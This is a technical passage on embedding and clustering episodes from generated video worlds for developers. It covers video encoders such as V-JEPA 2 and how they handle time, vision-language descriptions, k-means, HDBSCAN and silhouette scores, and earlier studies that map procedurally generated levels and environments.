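V-JEPA 2, from Meta, learned from video without captions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels on each side, hid some of the blocks, and trained the model to predict the features of the missing ones. The training minimises

$$\left\| P\big(\Delta, E(x)\big) - \bar E(y) \right\|_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the full clip, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is a predictor and $\Delta$ marks where the missing blocks belong. $\bar E$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the targets. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the predicted features and the real ones.

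Predicting features rather than pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and focus on things like the path of a moving object. The encoder may handle a cartoon world less well than a realistic one, because Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source of training data partly to reduce cartoon- and clipart-style video.

V-JEPA 2 encodes a clip of 64 frames at 256 × 256 pixels as 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 vectors. It scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a set of short clips in 174 categories such as pushing something from left to right, but that score depends on a small extra network that learned from labelled clips how to combine the vectors. A developer with a million unlabelled episodes would most likely average them instead.

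Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, show how much information can be lost by averaging a clip's features. They took kitchen videos of 17 pairs of opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge, and averaged V-JEPA 2's features for each clip. A simple trained classifier told the two actions apart 66% of the time, and comparison with the nearest labelled clips did so 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The 60% figure is the better guide to clustering, because k-means also relies on distances. Even that figure may overstate how much the vectors reflect the order of events, since a fridge that has just been opened looks different from one that has just been closed.

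The features hold more information about an action's direction before they are averaged. Alrasheed and colleagues played clips backwards and used a trained network to classify the full set of features. With V-JEPA 2, 77% of the predictions that changed switched to an opposite action. With VideoPrism, a Google encoder trained partly on video-text pairs, 43% did. More training data doesn't seem to help with direction. The first V-JEPA learned from about one eleventh as many clips as V-JEPA 2 but did slightly better on the pairs of opposite kitchen actions.

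### Appearance counts for more than movement

An encoder can do well on many video benchmarks by recognising objects and places. For example, a cello in the picture is usually enough to identify "playing cello". *TT-VidT* (2026) reports that features from a single frame explain much of the recognition on *HMDB51*, a standard set of action clips. *TRoVe* (2025) searched for mistakes that such shortcuts cause. It found that when there was a swimming pool in the background, one video-text encoder often labelled people turning somersaults as springboard diving or jumping into a pool.

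Huberman and colleagues tested for this bias. They generated 250 reference videos and two variants of each. One variant kept the movement but changed something else, such as the art style, the camera angle or the moving subject, and the other kept the look but changed the movement. The encoder had to rank the variant with the same movement closer to the reference. They also built a small test from 40 real videos, each with 1,000 candidates.

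| Encoder | Generated videos, all changes | Generated videos, new art style | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 44.4% | 24% | 12.5% |
| VideoPrism | 54.4% | 22% | 12.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.4% | 46% | 27.5% |
| DINOv2 with the extra moments | 86.4% | 78% | 42.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 with the extra moments | 84.4% | 72% | 27.5% |

The real-video scores are rough because they are based on only 40 videos, so 42.5% is 17 videos and 27.5% is 11. The effect of art style is clearer. A generator can draw the same market walk as a photograph or as a watercolour, and most of these encoders would tend to put the watercolour near other watercolours. This is useful for mapping what the worlds look like, but it is a serious problem for mapping what agents learn to do in them.

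The moments help a lot here even though they don't capture order, so this test mostly measures how things move and is a weak test of direction in time. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) tested direction with 990 clips and their reversed copies. They used Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which ranked first among the 25 models that El Assadi and colleagues compared on text and video tasks. Its vectors for a clip and the reversed copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. The model ranked the right clip first for 89.5% of the captions when the collection held only the forward clips, but for only 55.5% when the reversed copies were added.

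Oyama and colleagues then trained the model further to separate each clip from its own reversal. Its score rose from 55.5% to 63.2%, and ordinary retrieval stayed as good as before. But on one benchmark of opposite actions, the new model was about ten points worse when the competing clips showed the same verb with a different object. They also found that information about time peaks in or just after the middle layers of the network and fades towards the output. A developer who needs to capture direction in time might therefore do better with vectors from an earlier layer than with the standard embedding.

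First-person worlds add a further problem because much of the agent's behaviour, such as walking or turning its head, reaches the encoder as camera motion. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) tested how well a small trained probe could recognise camera motion from different layers of the vision encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. The probe did best on a fairly early layer and less well on later ones. But a developer already has the agent's key presses and can add them to the vector separately.

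High similarity between two vectors doesn't guarantee that the videos look alike, either. Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out half of the blocks in each clip and compared the vectors before and after. VideoPrism's vectors kept a similarity above 0.98, yet a trained classifier could then name the right action in only 2.7% of the clips. The vectors from V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 version of Meta's encoder, changed more, but a classifier could still name the right action in 46.1%. With some encoders, a badly damaged world could therefore sit beside the intact ones instead of forming its own cluster.

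### Small objects and counts

Averaging over a frame's patches reduces the influence of small objects, just as averaging over time does for brief events. If an encoder divides a frame into 256 patches, an object that fills one patch contributes about 0.4% of the frame's average. Adding a fourth lantern to a row of three might change the average by no more than that. The effect can be larger because the encoder mixes information between patches before the averaging, but the averaging itself does not ensure that the number of objects is preserved.

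Small physical details can survive in the full set of features. Alrasheed and colleagues tested two encoders on 1,992 clips of people pretending to do things, such as picking up an object without touching it. V-JEPA 2 beat VideoMAEv2, an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels, in nearly every category, and its lead was larger when missing contact was the only clue. The test paired both encoders with a trained network, which a clustering pipeline lacks. Huberman and colleagues report that their method still fails on very subtle movement, such as breathing, and on actions defined by a lack of movement, such as waiting. An agent that is stuck and stands still for two minutes may be hard to tell from one waiting for a gate to open.

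None of these tests measures counting, so it is unclear how well a video vector records the number of lanterns or guards. When the count matters, asking a vision-language model for it is safer.

### Describing the episode in words

This route uses Clio's method, with a vision-language model filling in the facets from sampled frames. Text embeddings separate opposites much better than video embeddings do. In tests by Oyama and colleagues, the captions of a clip and its reversal were on average 0.67 apart, compared with 0.29 for the clips themselves. A correct description of a door closing will have a clearly different vector from a description of a door opening.

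Vision-language models often get the direction of events wrong. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) tested seven models on 95 clips that run backwards. When six of them made a mistake, they typically described the event as if it ran forwards. One clip is a reversed recording of a building site, in which the building comes apart, but the models answered that it was "being constructed". The language model seems to be part of the cause. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) trained probes on successive stages of Qwen2.5-VL to tell forward clips from reversed ones. The probes were right 73% of the time at the vision encoder and 68% in an early language layer, but only 51 to 53% in the late layers that shape the answer.

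A model that has learned how events usually go tends to describe the usual event. This may be a bigger problem for generated worlds than for ordinary video, because a developer is looking for worlds in which something unusual happens.

Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) ran the closest test to the developer's problem. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*, they asked small vision-language models what the player was doing and which character appeared in clips from the video game *Bleeding Edge*. Without further training, the best scored below 30% on actions and below 18% on characters. They scored each answer against a reference text, so some reasonable answers may have lost marks for their wording.

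They then trained 0.07% of one model's parameters on about 32,000 labelled gameplay clips and had the model answer questions about episodes from WHAM, a world model that generates footage of the same game. Human graders put its accuracy at 75% on actions and 90% on characters. In six game environments it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy on actions ranged from 66 to 83%. The clips were only 14 frames long, so the results don't show how the model would handle a three-minute walk.

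Spacing out the frames made the model much more accurate. In tests on recorded gameplay, a model given two evenly spaced frames answered 83% of the open-ended action questions correctly, compared with 65% when it was given the first two frames. A developer who can use only a few frames should take them from across the whole episode.

Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, found a similar gap between how well 15 models judged objects and how well they judged movements. The strongest models at the time matched people at comparing sizes, with 92 to 100% correct. Nearly all the models were close to guessing at telling one path of movement from another, and some tended to judge that blue objects were moving faster than green ones.

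Newer models have similar trouble telling success from failure. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of episodes in simple grid worlds. One episode in each pair succeeds. In the other, a small change to the world makes the same sequence of actions fail. A judge gets a pair right if it accepts the success and rejects the failure, so random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. On 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 got 47% right from pictures and 77% when given the state of the world directly, so much of the difficulty was in reading the pictures. In a larger test with 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 got 32% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 9%. Stronger models released since then may do better.

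A description of what is in a scene therefore deserves more trust than a description of how things moved or whether the agent succeeded. A developer could check descriptions of movement and success against the recorded actions. If the agent pressed "left" for three seconds but is described as going straight on, the developer has found either an error in the description or a failure of the world to respond properly.

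### What the frames don't contain

A video encoder's input lacks some of the information a developer wants. It doesn't include the score, as the swapped awnings showed, and it reflects the world's rules only through their visible effects. For example, a locked door looks the same as an unlocked one until the agent tries the handle.

The numbers also leave out places the agent never visited. A second agent with the same prompt might turn the other way and walk into a street with no floor. To compare worlds rather than paths, a developer would need several episodes from each prompt, preferably with agents that explore in different directions.

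The developer can add some of the missing information to the vector. One way is to make a separate vector of length 1 for each kind of information, multiply each by the square root of a chosen weight, and join them end to end. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the similarity of two joined vectors is the weighted average of the similarities of their parts:

$$\cos(z, z') = \sum_i w_i \cos(u_i, u_i')$$

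Take the market episode with the task "go to the stall with the green awning". A second episode shows the same market, but the task is to leave by the north gate. A third is set in a forest, and the task is to go to the tree with the green ribbon. Suppose the similarities to the first episode are:

| Compared with the first episode | Frames | Task text | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same market, leave by the gate | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
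| Forest, find the green ribbon | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The closest episode is the one in the same market if we use frames alone, but the one in the forest if we use equal weights. Both results are reasonable, because the first map groups episodes by place and the second begins to group them by task.

A single encoder can also combine the different kinds of input. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Loher, Twu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that turns any combination of video, images, sound and text into one vector. This saves work, but the developer no longer sets how much each input counts. More input can also make the vectors worse for a given purpose. El Assadi and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without sound. Adding sound improved the results when people had labelled the clips from both picture and sound, and worsened them when people had used the picture alone. If a developer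 adds Genie 4's soundtrack, the worlds might be grouped by their background music.

Actions are easy to add, for example as the share of the episode the agent spent turning, walking or standing still. They capture movement, which vision encoders record poorly. To plan a robot arm's movements, Assran and colleagues built V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA 2 that learned from 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the next frame's features from the earlier frames and the robot's actions. Researchers could use a similar model for generated worlds to compare the predicted features with the actual ones. A large gap might point to a world in which actions don't have their normal effects.

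Adding the score may not be enough to separate faulty episodes from the rest. Suppose one number records whether the agent reached the right stall and another whether it got a high score. A proper success is (1, 1) and an ordinary failure is (0, 0). The episode with the swapped awnings, in which the agent went to the wrong stall and scored 80, is (0, 1). It is 1 away from each of the others, so k-means could group it with either. If faulty episodes are rare, they will probably be scattered among the successes and failures. A third number that is 1 whenever the first two disagree moves the faulty episode to (0, 1, 1), while the others become (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). All three are then $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the faulty episodes can form their own cluster. But the first number has to come from a vision-language model that can tell which stall the agent reached.

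## How are the episodes grouped, and has it worked on recorded episodes?

A good embedding can place the episode with the swapped awnings away from ordinary successes and failures, but the clustering algorithm still has to group it with similar episodes. K-means divides the whole collection into as many clusters as the developer chooses. Agglomerative clustering merges neighbouring episodes and groups until those left are farther apart than a set limit, and HDBSCAN forms clusters from dense regions.

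### K-means on six episodes

K-means looks for $k$ centroids that make the total squared distance between the embeddings and their own centroids as small as possible:

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x \in C_j} |x - \mu_j|^2$$

Here $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ is its centroid. The algorithm alternates between assigning every embedding to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the average of the embeddings assigned to it. Neither step can increase $J$, so the algorithm converges, though not always to the grouping with the lowest $J$.

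Suppose six episodes have the two-number embeddings A (1, 1), B (1, 4), C (4, 1), D (7, 6), E (9, 6) and F (8, 9). The developer asks for two clusters, and the algorithm happens to start with its centroids on A and B.

1. The squared distance from C is 9 to A and 18 to B, so C joins A. D, E and F are all nearer to B. The centroids move to (2.5, 1) for A and C, and (6.25, 6.25) for the other four. $J$ is now 56.
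2. B is at a squared distance of 11.25 from A and C's centroid and about 32.6 from its own, so it switches. The centroids move to (2, 2) and (8, 7), and $J$ falls to 20.
3. No episode switches, so the algorithm stops with the clusters A, B, C and D, E, F.

Developers often scale all embeddings to length 1 before doing this. For such vectors, $|a-b|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so the nearest vector is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. *IronViT* (2026), a project that trains image encoders, rescales the centroids to length 1 as well.

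K-means puts a straight border halfway between neighbouring centroids. This works well for round groups of similar width, but badly for long or curved ones. If a generator's beach worlds vary gradually from noon to midnight, their embeddings may form a long chain, which k-means will tend to split into several clusters.

The developer can't choose $k$ by minimising $J$, because more clusters always allow a smaller $J$. For the six episodes, the best $J$ is 111.5 with one cluster, 20 with two, 12.5 with three and 0 with six. The large drop followed by a small one suggests two clusters, but $J$ seldom levels off so clearly for large collections of embeddings.

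*SARL* (2026) clusters the steps in a language model's reasoning and sets $k$ near the square root of the number of items. This rule would give 1,000 clusters for a million episodes. But *SARL* applies it to much smaller collections, and how much someone is willing to read is probably as good a basis for $k$ as any.

### Joining neighbours and finding crowds

**Agglomerative clustering** starts with every episode in its own cluster and keeps joining the two closest clusters. With average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the average distance between a member of one and a member of the other. For the six episodes, D and E join at a distance of 2, A and B at 3 (A and C are equally close), F joins D and E at 3.16, and C joins A and B at 3.62. The two remaining clusters are 8.10 apart.

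The developer then chooses a distance threshold instead of a number of clusters. Any threshold between 3.62 and 8.10 gives the same two clusters as k-means, and a threshold below 2 leaves each of the six episodes in its own cluster. The other linkage rules favour clusters of other shapes. If the algorithm measures only the distance between the closest members of two clusters, it can keep a long chain of episodes in one cluster, but a few stray episodes can also cause it to merge two groups that have little in common.

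A plain version of the algorithm compares every pair of episodes. A million episodes make about 500 billion pairs, and storing the distances at four bytes each would take two terabytes. K-means with 1,000 clusters needs only a billion comparisons per round.

**HDBSCAN** starts from density. For each embedding $a$ it measures the core distance, $\text{core}(a)$, which is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour and is small in a crowded region. It then replaces the distance between $a$ and $b$ with

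$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ |a-b|\}$$

which pushes isolated points further away from everything else. The algorithm links all the points as cheaply as it can, removes the longest links first, and keeps the groups that hold together over a wide range of thresholds. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and the clusters can have any shape. It leaves some points out of every cluster.

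*SARL* uses k-means for mathematical reasoning, where the steps follow a fairly regular order, and HDBSCAN for open-ended questions, where the steps vary more. *TriPSS* (2025) uses HDBSCAN to pick out key frames from videos. It represents each cluster by its medoid, the real frame with the smallest total distance to the others. Medoids would also help the reader of a map, because each one would be a real episode the reader could watch, unlike a centroid.

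HDBSCAN assumes that points are sparser between clusters than within them. If market walks blend gradually into street walks, HDBSCAN may put both into one large cluster.

### What the silhouette score rewards

A developer who has no labels can still check whether the clusters are compact and far apart. The most common measure is the **silhouette score**. For one episode, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

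$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The score is near 1 for an episode deep inside a well-separated cluster, 0 for one on the border between two clusters, and negative for one closer to another cluster than to its own. For episode B in the example, $a$ is 3.62 and $b$ is 7.72, so $s$ is 0.53. The average over all six episodes is 0.61.

Data with no groups can score nearly as well as these two obvious groups. Cutting a line of evenly spread points into three equal pieces gives an average silhouette of about 0.59, even though no gap separates the pieces. An evenly filled square would score lower because more of its points lie near a border, and in general the score depends a lot on the number of dimensions.

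In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, distances tend to be similar to one another, which lowers the silhouette score even when the groups are real. If the members of a cluster are on average 1.2 apart and 1.4 from members of the nearest other cluster, the score is only 0.14. A score of 0.14 in 768 dimensions may therefore reflect more structure than a score of 0.5 in two dimensions.

Some researchers use the silhouette to choose $k$. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) did this to cluster phrases for the abilities that video questions require, such as recognising text. It tried values of $k$ from 10 to 100 and reports that 86 clusters scored best, at 0.138, although the sweep went up in steps of 5, which would have included 85 and 90 but not 86. The paper concludes that the tasks have a clearly structured distribution, but a score of 0.138 is too low to support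 that, even for high-dimensional vectors. People then went through the 86 clusters by hand and reduced them to 22 abilities.

### Clustering an episode as a path

So far each episode has had a single vector. A developer can instead keep a sequence of vectors and cluster whole paths through the embedding space. Khrapchenkov, in *Dataset Video Clustering with Time Series K-Means Applied to Embedding Vectors*, a recipe from the AI Robot Association (AIRoA) published in January 2026, does this for recordings of robots performing tasks:

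1. NVIDIA's Cosmos Curator software cuts each recording into clips of about five seconds and encodes every clip as one vector.
2. The code resamples each sequence to six vectors, because the clustering function needs sequences of equal length.
3. UMAP reduces each vector to two numbers.
4. K-means sorts the paths into three clusters, with soft dynamic time warping as the measure of distance.

A three-minute episode has 36 clips, but the code resamples the sequence at only six evenly spaced positions, which fall exactly on clips 1, 8, 15, 22, 29 and 36. The other 30 clips have no effect on the result. If the awning turns red in clip 10 and the agent has left the market by clip 15, the resampled sequence doesn't include the change. The developer can raise the number of points by editing one value, but this takes more computation.

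UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours (15 in this recipe), then places all the points on a plane, pulling linked points together and pushing the others apart. It preserves neighbourhoods fairly well, but the distances between groups mean little. Clio uses UMAP only for display, whereas the AIRoA recipe clusters the points by their two UMAP coordinates, so it can't recover anything UMAP has lost.

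**Dynamic time warping** (DTW) compares two paths without requiring the same thing to happen at the same moment. It matches each point on one path with one or more points on the other, always in order, and takes the cheapest matching $\pi$:

$$\text{DTW}(x,y) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}|x_i - y_j|^2$$

Suppose 0 stands for the street and 1 for the market. One agent waits before entering the market (0, 0, 1) and another enters at once (0, 1, 1). Comparing the paths point by point gives a squared distance of 1. DTW matches the first agent's two street points to the second's one, and its one market point to the second's two, so the distance is 0. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum over alignments with a smooth approximation, so k-means can more easily compute an average path as each cluster's centre.

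DTW can also keep the order of events, which averaging loses. With 0 for a closed door and 1 for an open one, the two door episodes from the discussion of averaging become 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 1, and their DTW distance is 2. But because DTW ignores speed, an agent that is stuck outside the market for two minutes can look exactly like one that walks straight in.

Khrapchenkov reports a silhouette of 0.67 as an example of how to score the result. There are several reasons not to read it as evidence that the clusters are good:

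- The code computes the score on UMAP's two numbers. UMAP has already pulled neighbours together and may have widened the gaps, so the original vectors could be much less cleanly separated.
- Before scoring, the code averages the six points of each path. Paths that wander and cross can have tidy, well-separated averages.
- Two dimensions make high scores easier to get. The evenly spread line, with no groups in it, scored 0.59.

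Averaging also discards the order of events, so the score can't measure whether the method captures it. A cluster of opening doors and a cluster of closing doors would have the same averages and a silhouette near 0, even if the algorithm had sorted them perfectly. A high score shows that the clusters differ in their average position, which ordinary k-means on one averaged vector per recording might have found just as well. Scoring the clusters with soft-DTW distances between the original sequences would be a fairer test, and checking them against the robots' known tasks would be better still.

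Driving researchers have tried similar methods. According to *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025), one earlier group applied DTW to the paths of road users, ran k-means and judged the result by its silhouette score. Another learned embeddings of individual traffic scenes, without the events before and after, and clustered them hierarchically. Its clusters matched types of scene that people recognise.

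### Twenty-four robot tasks

*Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a more detailed test on robot recordings. Its method, LAVLA, clusters the internal embeddings of NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.5. One part of GR00T processes the camera picture and the written command. Another part uses both to refine random noise into a movement in four steps.

The researchers took 24,000 samples, 1,000 from each of 24 tasks in which a humanoid robot handles objects on a table. Each sample is a single moment in a recording, so LAVLA groups moments rather than whole episodes. The researchers chose agglomerative clustering with average linkage because it did better in early trials than k-means and DBSCAN (a simpler relative of HDBSCAN).

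They also tried two ways of cleaning up the embeddings. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They kept 100 of these. The other was a weighting scheme that takes the embeddings of the picture and command and scales each by how strongly the movement part draws on it. The averages over GR00T's layers and refinement steps were:

| Embeddings | Silhouette | Number of clusters |
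|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 15,704 |
| Weighted | 0.14 | 3,835 |
| Reduced with PCA | 0.13 | 26 |
| Weighted and reduced | 0.16 | 7 |

Without weighting or PCA, LAVLA split 24,000 samples into 15,704 clusters, an average of 1.5 samples per cluster. The researchers attribute this to noise in the early refinement steps, where the algorithm left every sample in its own cluster, and to the high number of dimensions. Many dimensions can make most distances nearly equal. Among random 768-dimensional vectors of length 1, for example, about 95% of pairs are between 1.36 and 1.47 apart, so a threshold of 1.3 leaves nearly every vector alone and one of 1.5 merges nearly all of them. The problem is less extreme with real embeddings, but the right threshold is still hard to find. LAVLA's thresholds ranged from about 2.7 to 110 depending on the layer and the method, and the researchers picked them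 by trying many values and keeping the best.

The average of 26 clusters is probably close to the number of tasks (24) only by coincidence, because the number of clusters varied widely between layers, with a standard deviation of 72. With weighting added, the average fell to 7, too few for each task to have its own cluster.

The largest clusters differed in how far into an episode their moments fell and in the position of the robot's arms, and these differences were bigger in the part of GR00T that produces movements. For generated worlds, this suggests that embeddings from inside the agent might group episodes by the phase of a task or the way the agent moves, which the video encoders discussed earlier capture poorly.

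The descriptions were much less useful. The vision-language model, LLaVA 72B, wrote one sentence for each of the ten largest clusters. It described one cluster as "The robot's hand picks up an object and places it into a container." Its sentence for another cluster left out the word "hand" and added that the object came from a surface.

LAVLA scored the descriptions with CLIPSIM, which uses the image-text encoder CLIP to measure the similarity between a sentence and the frames of each sample. The average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23 for all the layers reported. CLIPSIM doesn't distinguish specific descriptions from generic ones, because a sentence about picking up an object fits every cluster in the collection.

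The researchers partly blame the data, because the recordings look alike and the clips are short. A world generator's full output should be far more varied. But a developer may face the same problem as LAVLA within the market cluster and its neighbours, where thousands of walks past stalls may differ in ways a one-sentence description leaves out.

In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) embedded captions of recorded driving clips with all-mpnet-base-v2, the text encoder that Clio uses, but the resulting clusters had no coherent driving characteristics. Features based on each caption's distinctive words gave more coherent groups. Captions of driving probably share most of their general meaning, so the few words that matter have little influence on the embedding. The same could happen with a million descriptions of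 an agent walking somewhere.

They also tested whether groups were useful for training, which silhouette scores don't measure. In their main experiments they grouped ten-second clips by city, measured how much extra clips from each city improved a self-driving model, and then kept adding clips from whichever city was predicted to give the largest gain. Their method needed up to 80% less data than other ways of selecting clips. So a grouping made without embeddings can be valuable for training if it separates episodes that teach a model different things.

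### Why use k-means on a continuum?

A map can be useful without separate groups, so low silhouette scores like LAVLA's don't show that a map is useless. Tamkin and colleagues tried several algorithms for Clio and chose k-means, which they say works "surprisingly well" for finding neighbourhoods in "a continuous manifold of conversation types", meaning that one type of conversation shades into the next.

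Such data has few gaps for an algorithm to find, but k-means does not need them. It divides the whole space and assigns every item to a cluster. Similar items on either side of a border may end up in different clusters, but each cluster is small enough to describe. K-means is also fast. The manual check of Clio's clusters found few misplaced conversations, and for someone reading the cluster descriptions, that accuracy matters most.

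Generated worlds probably form a continuum too. A developer can ask for a covered market in heavy rain, in drizzle or under a clear sky, and as the number of stalls drops from twenty to two, the market gradually becomes a street. K-means returns as many clusters as the developer asks for, even from pure noise, so getting 1,000 clusters doesn't mean that the generator makes 1,000 kinds of world.

Clusters also don't have to match the categories a person has in mind. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, learned embeddings of exam questions from records of which language models answered them correctly. They then ran k-means with 57 clusters on questions from 57 school and university subjects. Agreement between clusters and subjects was 0.38 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match, and many subjects were spread over several clusters. Some of the mismatch made sense. For example, a virology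 question about the share of a population with a disease is mostly arithmetic. Likewise, a cluster might mix market and forest episodes and still be what a developer needs, if those episodes exercise the same skill.

### How close has anyone come with generated worlds?

No published study appears to have clustered episodes from an interactive world generator such as Genie and described the clusters, so the evidence comes from related problems.

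The closest precedent uses much simpler generators. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on levels from hand-written generators for four 2D games. The researchers generated 1,000 levels for each game, listed which tile was at each position in a level, reduced each list to two numbers with PCA, and clustered the results with DBSCAN. They also included five human-designed levels per game to see where they would fall relative to the generated ones.

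For Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, the algorithm found three easily interpreted groups: levels with only green gems, levels with only blue gems, and levels with both. The Frogs levels fell into 19 groups because roads and rivers run across the whole screen. Zelda and Boulderdash had one group each.

The maps showed gaps in the generators. One human-designed Frogs level lay far from everything else because it had a river in the starting row, where the generator never puts one. All five human-designed Boulderdash levels were distant outliers, probably because they have a fixed amount of open space, while the generated ones are more like caves.

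But distance on the map predicted the agents' performance poorly. In Boulderdash, agents trained on generated levels still scored between 5 and 10 points on the outlying human levels, compared with 8 to 15 on generated ones. In Frogs, the best agent won 57% of difficult generated levels and none of the five human-designed ones, although four of those five lay near a cluster of generated levels. Justesen and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. The map compared tiles, and an agent's survival can depend on where a few tiles are placed.

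Game researchers had mapped level generators before that, usually without clustering. In expressive range analysis, a method from 2010, they plot a sample of levels on two measurements, such as linearity and number of enemies. Withington and Tokarchuk (2022), in *Visualising Generative Spaces Using Convolutional Neural Network Embeddings*, wanted to show more than two properties at once. They trained a network to predict four measurements of a level, then reduced its internal embeddings to two dimensions with PCA. They checked whether levels farther apart on the map also differed more in the measurements. The method did well in some settings, but it was inconsistent between Super Mario and the puzzle game Boxoban and sometimes failed altogether. The same check would be easy to run on generated worlds, with measurements such as the distance the agent walked.

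More recent generators write environments as code. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had a language model invent tasks and program worlds for them in a physics simulator. Their system embeds each new task's description and code, retrieves the most similar earlier tasks, and asks a model whether the new one is interestingly different. They also mapped a 200-iteration run with t-SNE, which, like UMAP, keeps neighbouring points together on a plane. Ball-kicking tasks gathered in one corner and navigation tasks in another. The researchers identified these regions by eye, without a clustering algorithm.

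Other projects use embeddings mainly to avoid repetition. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 code-based environments and filtered out scenarios that were too similar to earlier ones. *EnvScaler* (2026) plotted 191 environments with t-SNE and cited the scatter of the points as evidence of diversity. This evidence is weak because t-SNE spreads points across the plane even when the originals are close together. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes V-GameGym, which clusters existing game code to choose varied starting material for a generator, so its clusters don't describe the generator's output.

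Two projects measured the variety of generated environments without sorting them. Both used the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a collection contains. It starts from a table of similarities between all $n$ items, divides the table by $n$, and computes

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

from the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Two identical items score 1, and two with nothing in common score 2. *OccSim* (2026) applied the score to a learned driving simulator's own output, which makes it one of the few cases where researchers embedded what a world model generates. *SPADE* (2026) applied it to batches of 24 code-based environments. Batches from a single domain scored 14.8 to 16.5, and batches mixed from the whole run scored 21.3. A developer who saw only a score of 15 might not guess that all the environments came from one domain,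 and the number can't tell anyone which domain it was.

Clustering is already routine for the videos that world models learn from. For *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA ran k-means with 10,000 clusters on video embeddings and looked for near-duplicates within each cluster. With clusters of equal size, this needs 10,000 times fewer comparisons than checking every pair. NVIDIA removed about 30% of the training data this way and kept a later version of the step in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). K-means on video embeddings therefore works at a very large scale, but these clusters only had to bring near-copies together, and nobody needed to describe them. NVIDIA also used the same embeddings and clusters for a search engine that finds training videos from a typed phrase, which helped it track down problems in the data.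 A developer could search generated episodes the same way, at least for problems that someone has thought of.

*OSCAR* (2026), a world model for robots, groups recorded episodes by the appearance of five frames, then compares the robots' movements before treating two episodes as duplicates. This keeps episodes from the same kitchen if the robot does something different in each. Using the same order to map generated worlds would group them by place first, then by behaviour within each place.

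Developers have good reason to want better evidence of variety, since 46 of the 200 world-model papers surveyed in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) presented diversity as a main contribution. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that removing or clustering similar environments mostly measures surface variety, such as task wording, and may miss whether agents learn different abilities. It studies how agents behave in each environment and how training there changes the model. The Frogs result supports this argument, since levels that looked close on the map required something the agent hadn't learned.

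Published tests for finding faults still inspect worlds one at a time. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, the trained small model brought 72% of the planted anomalies into view and triggered 66% of them, but recognised only 19% of those it triggered. Gemini 4 Argon recognised 61%. The small model's recordings therefore contain many faults it failed to report, so they are good material for the planted-fault test suggested earlier.

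## How are the clusters named, and do the names fit?

The market cluster holds 4,201 episodes, or about 210 hours of video, but readers see only a title and two or three sentences describing it. A model writes these from a small share of the episodes, so the description depends on how the developer picks that share and what the model is given to compare it with.

### Choosing what the model reads

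The simplest way to name a cluster is to show a model the episodes nearest the centroid. These resemble one another, so the model can easily find what they have in common, but they also make the cluster look more uniform than it is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) shows this with clustered sentences. GPT-4.1 had to pick out the intruder among five sentences, four from one cluster and one from another. With the sentences nearest the centroid, it succeeded about 94% of the time, compared with 72 to 77% for random members and 20% for guessing. One of its mistakes came from a cluster that mixed opposite opinions on the same topic. A cluster of market walks could similarly mix agents that found their stall with agents that didn't, and the five most central episodes might all be successes.

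Random members, which Clio uses, represent the cluster better but are harder to summarise. A sentence that covers 50 varied walks may be "An agent moves through an outdoor area to reach a goal", which is true but too vague to be much use. Clio also gives the model summaries from just outside the cluster for comparison, which helps make the description more specific. If street walks lie next to the market cluster, the model has to mention the stalls to tell the two apart. But if the cluster contains rainy markets and the nearest one contains dry markets, the description may be mostly about rain, and a reader looking for markets could miss it.

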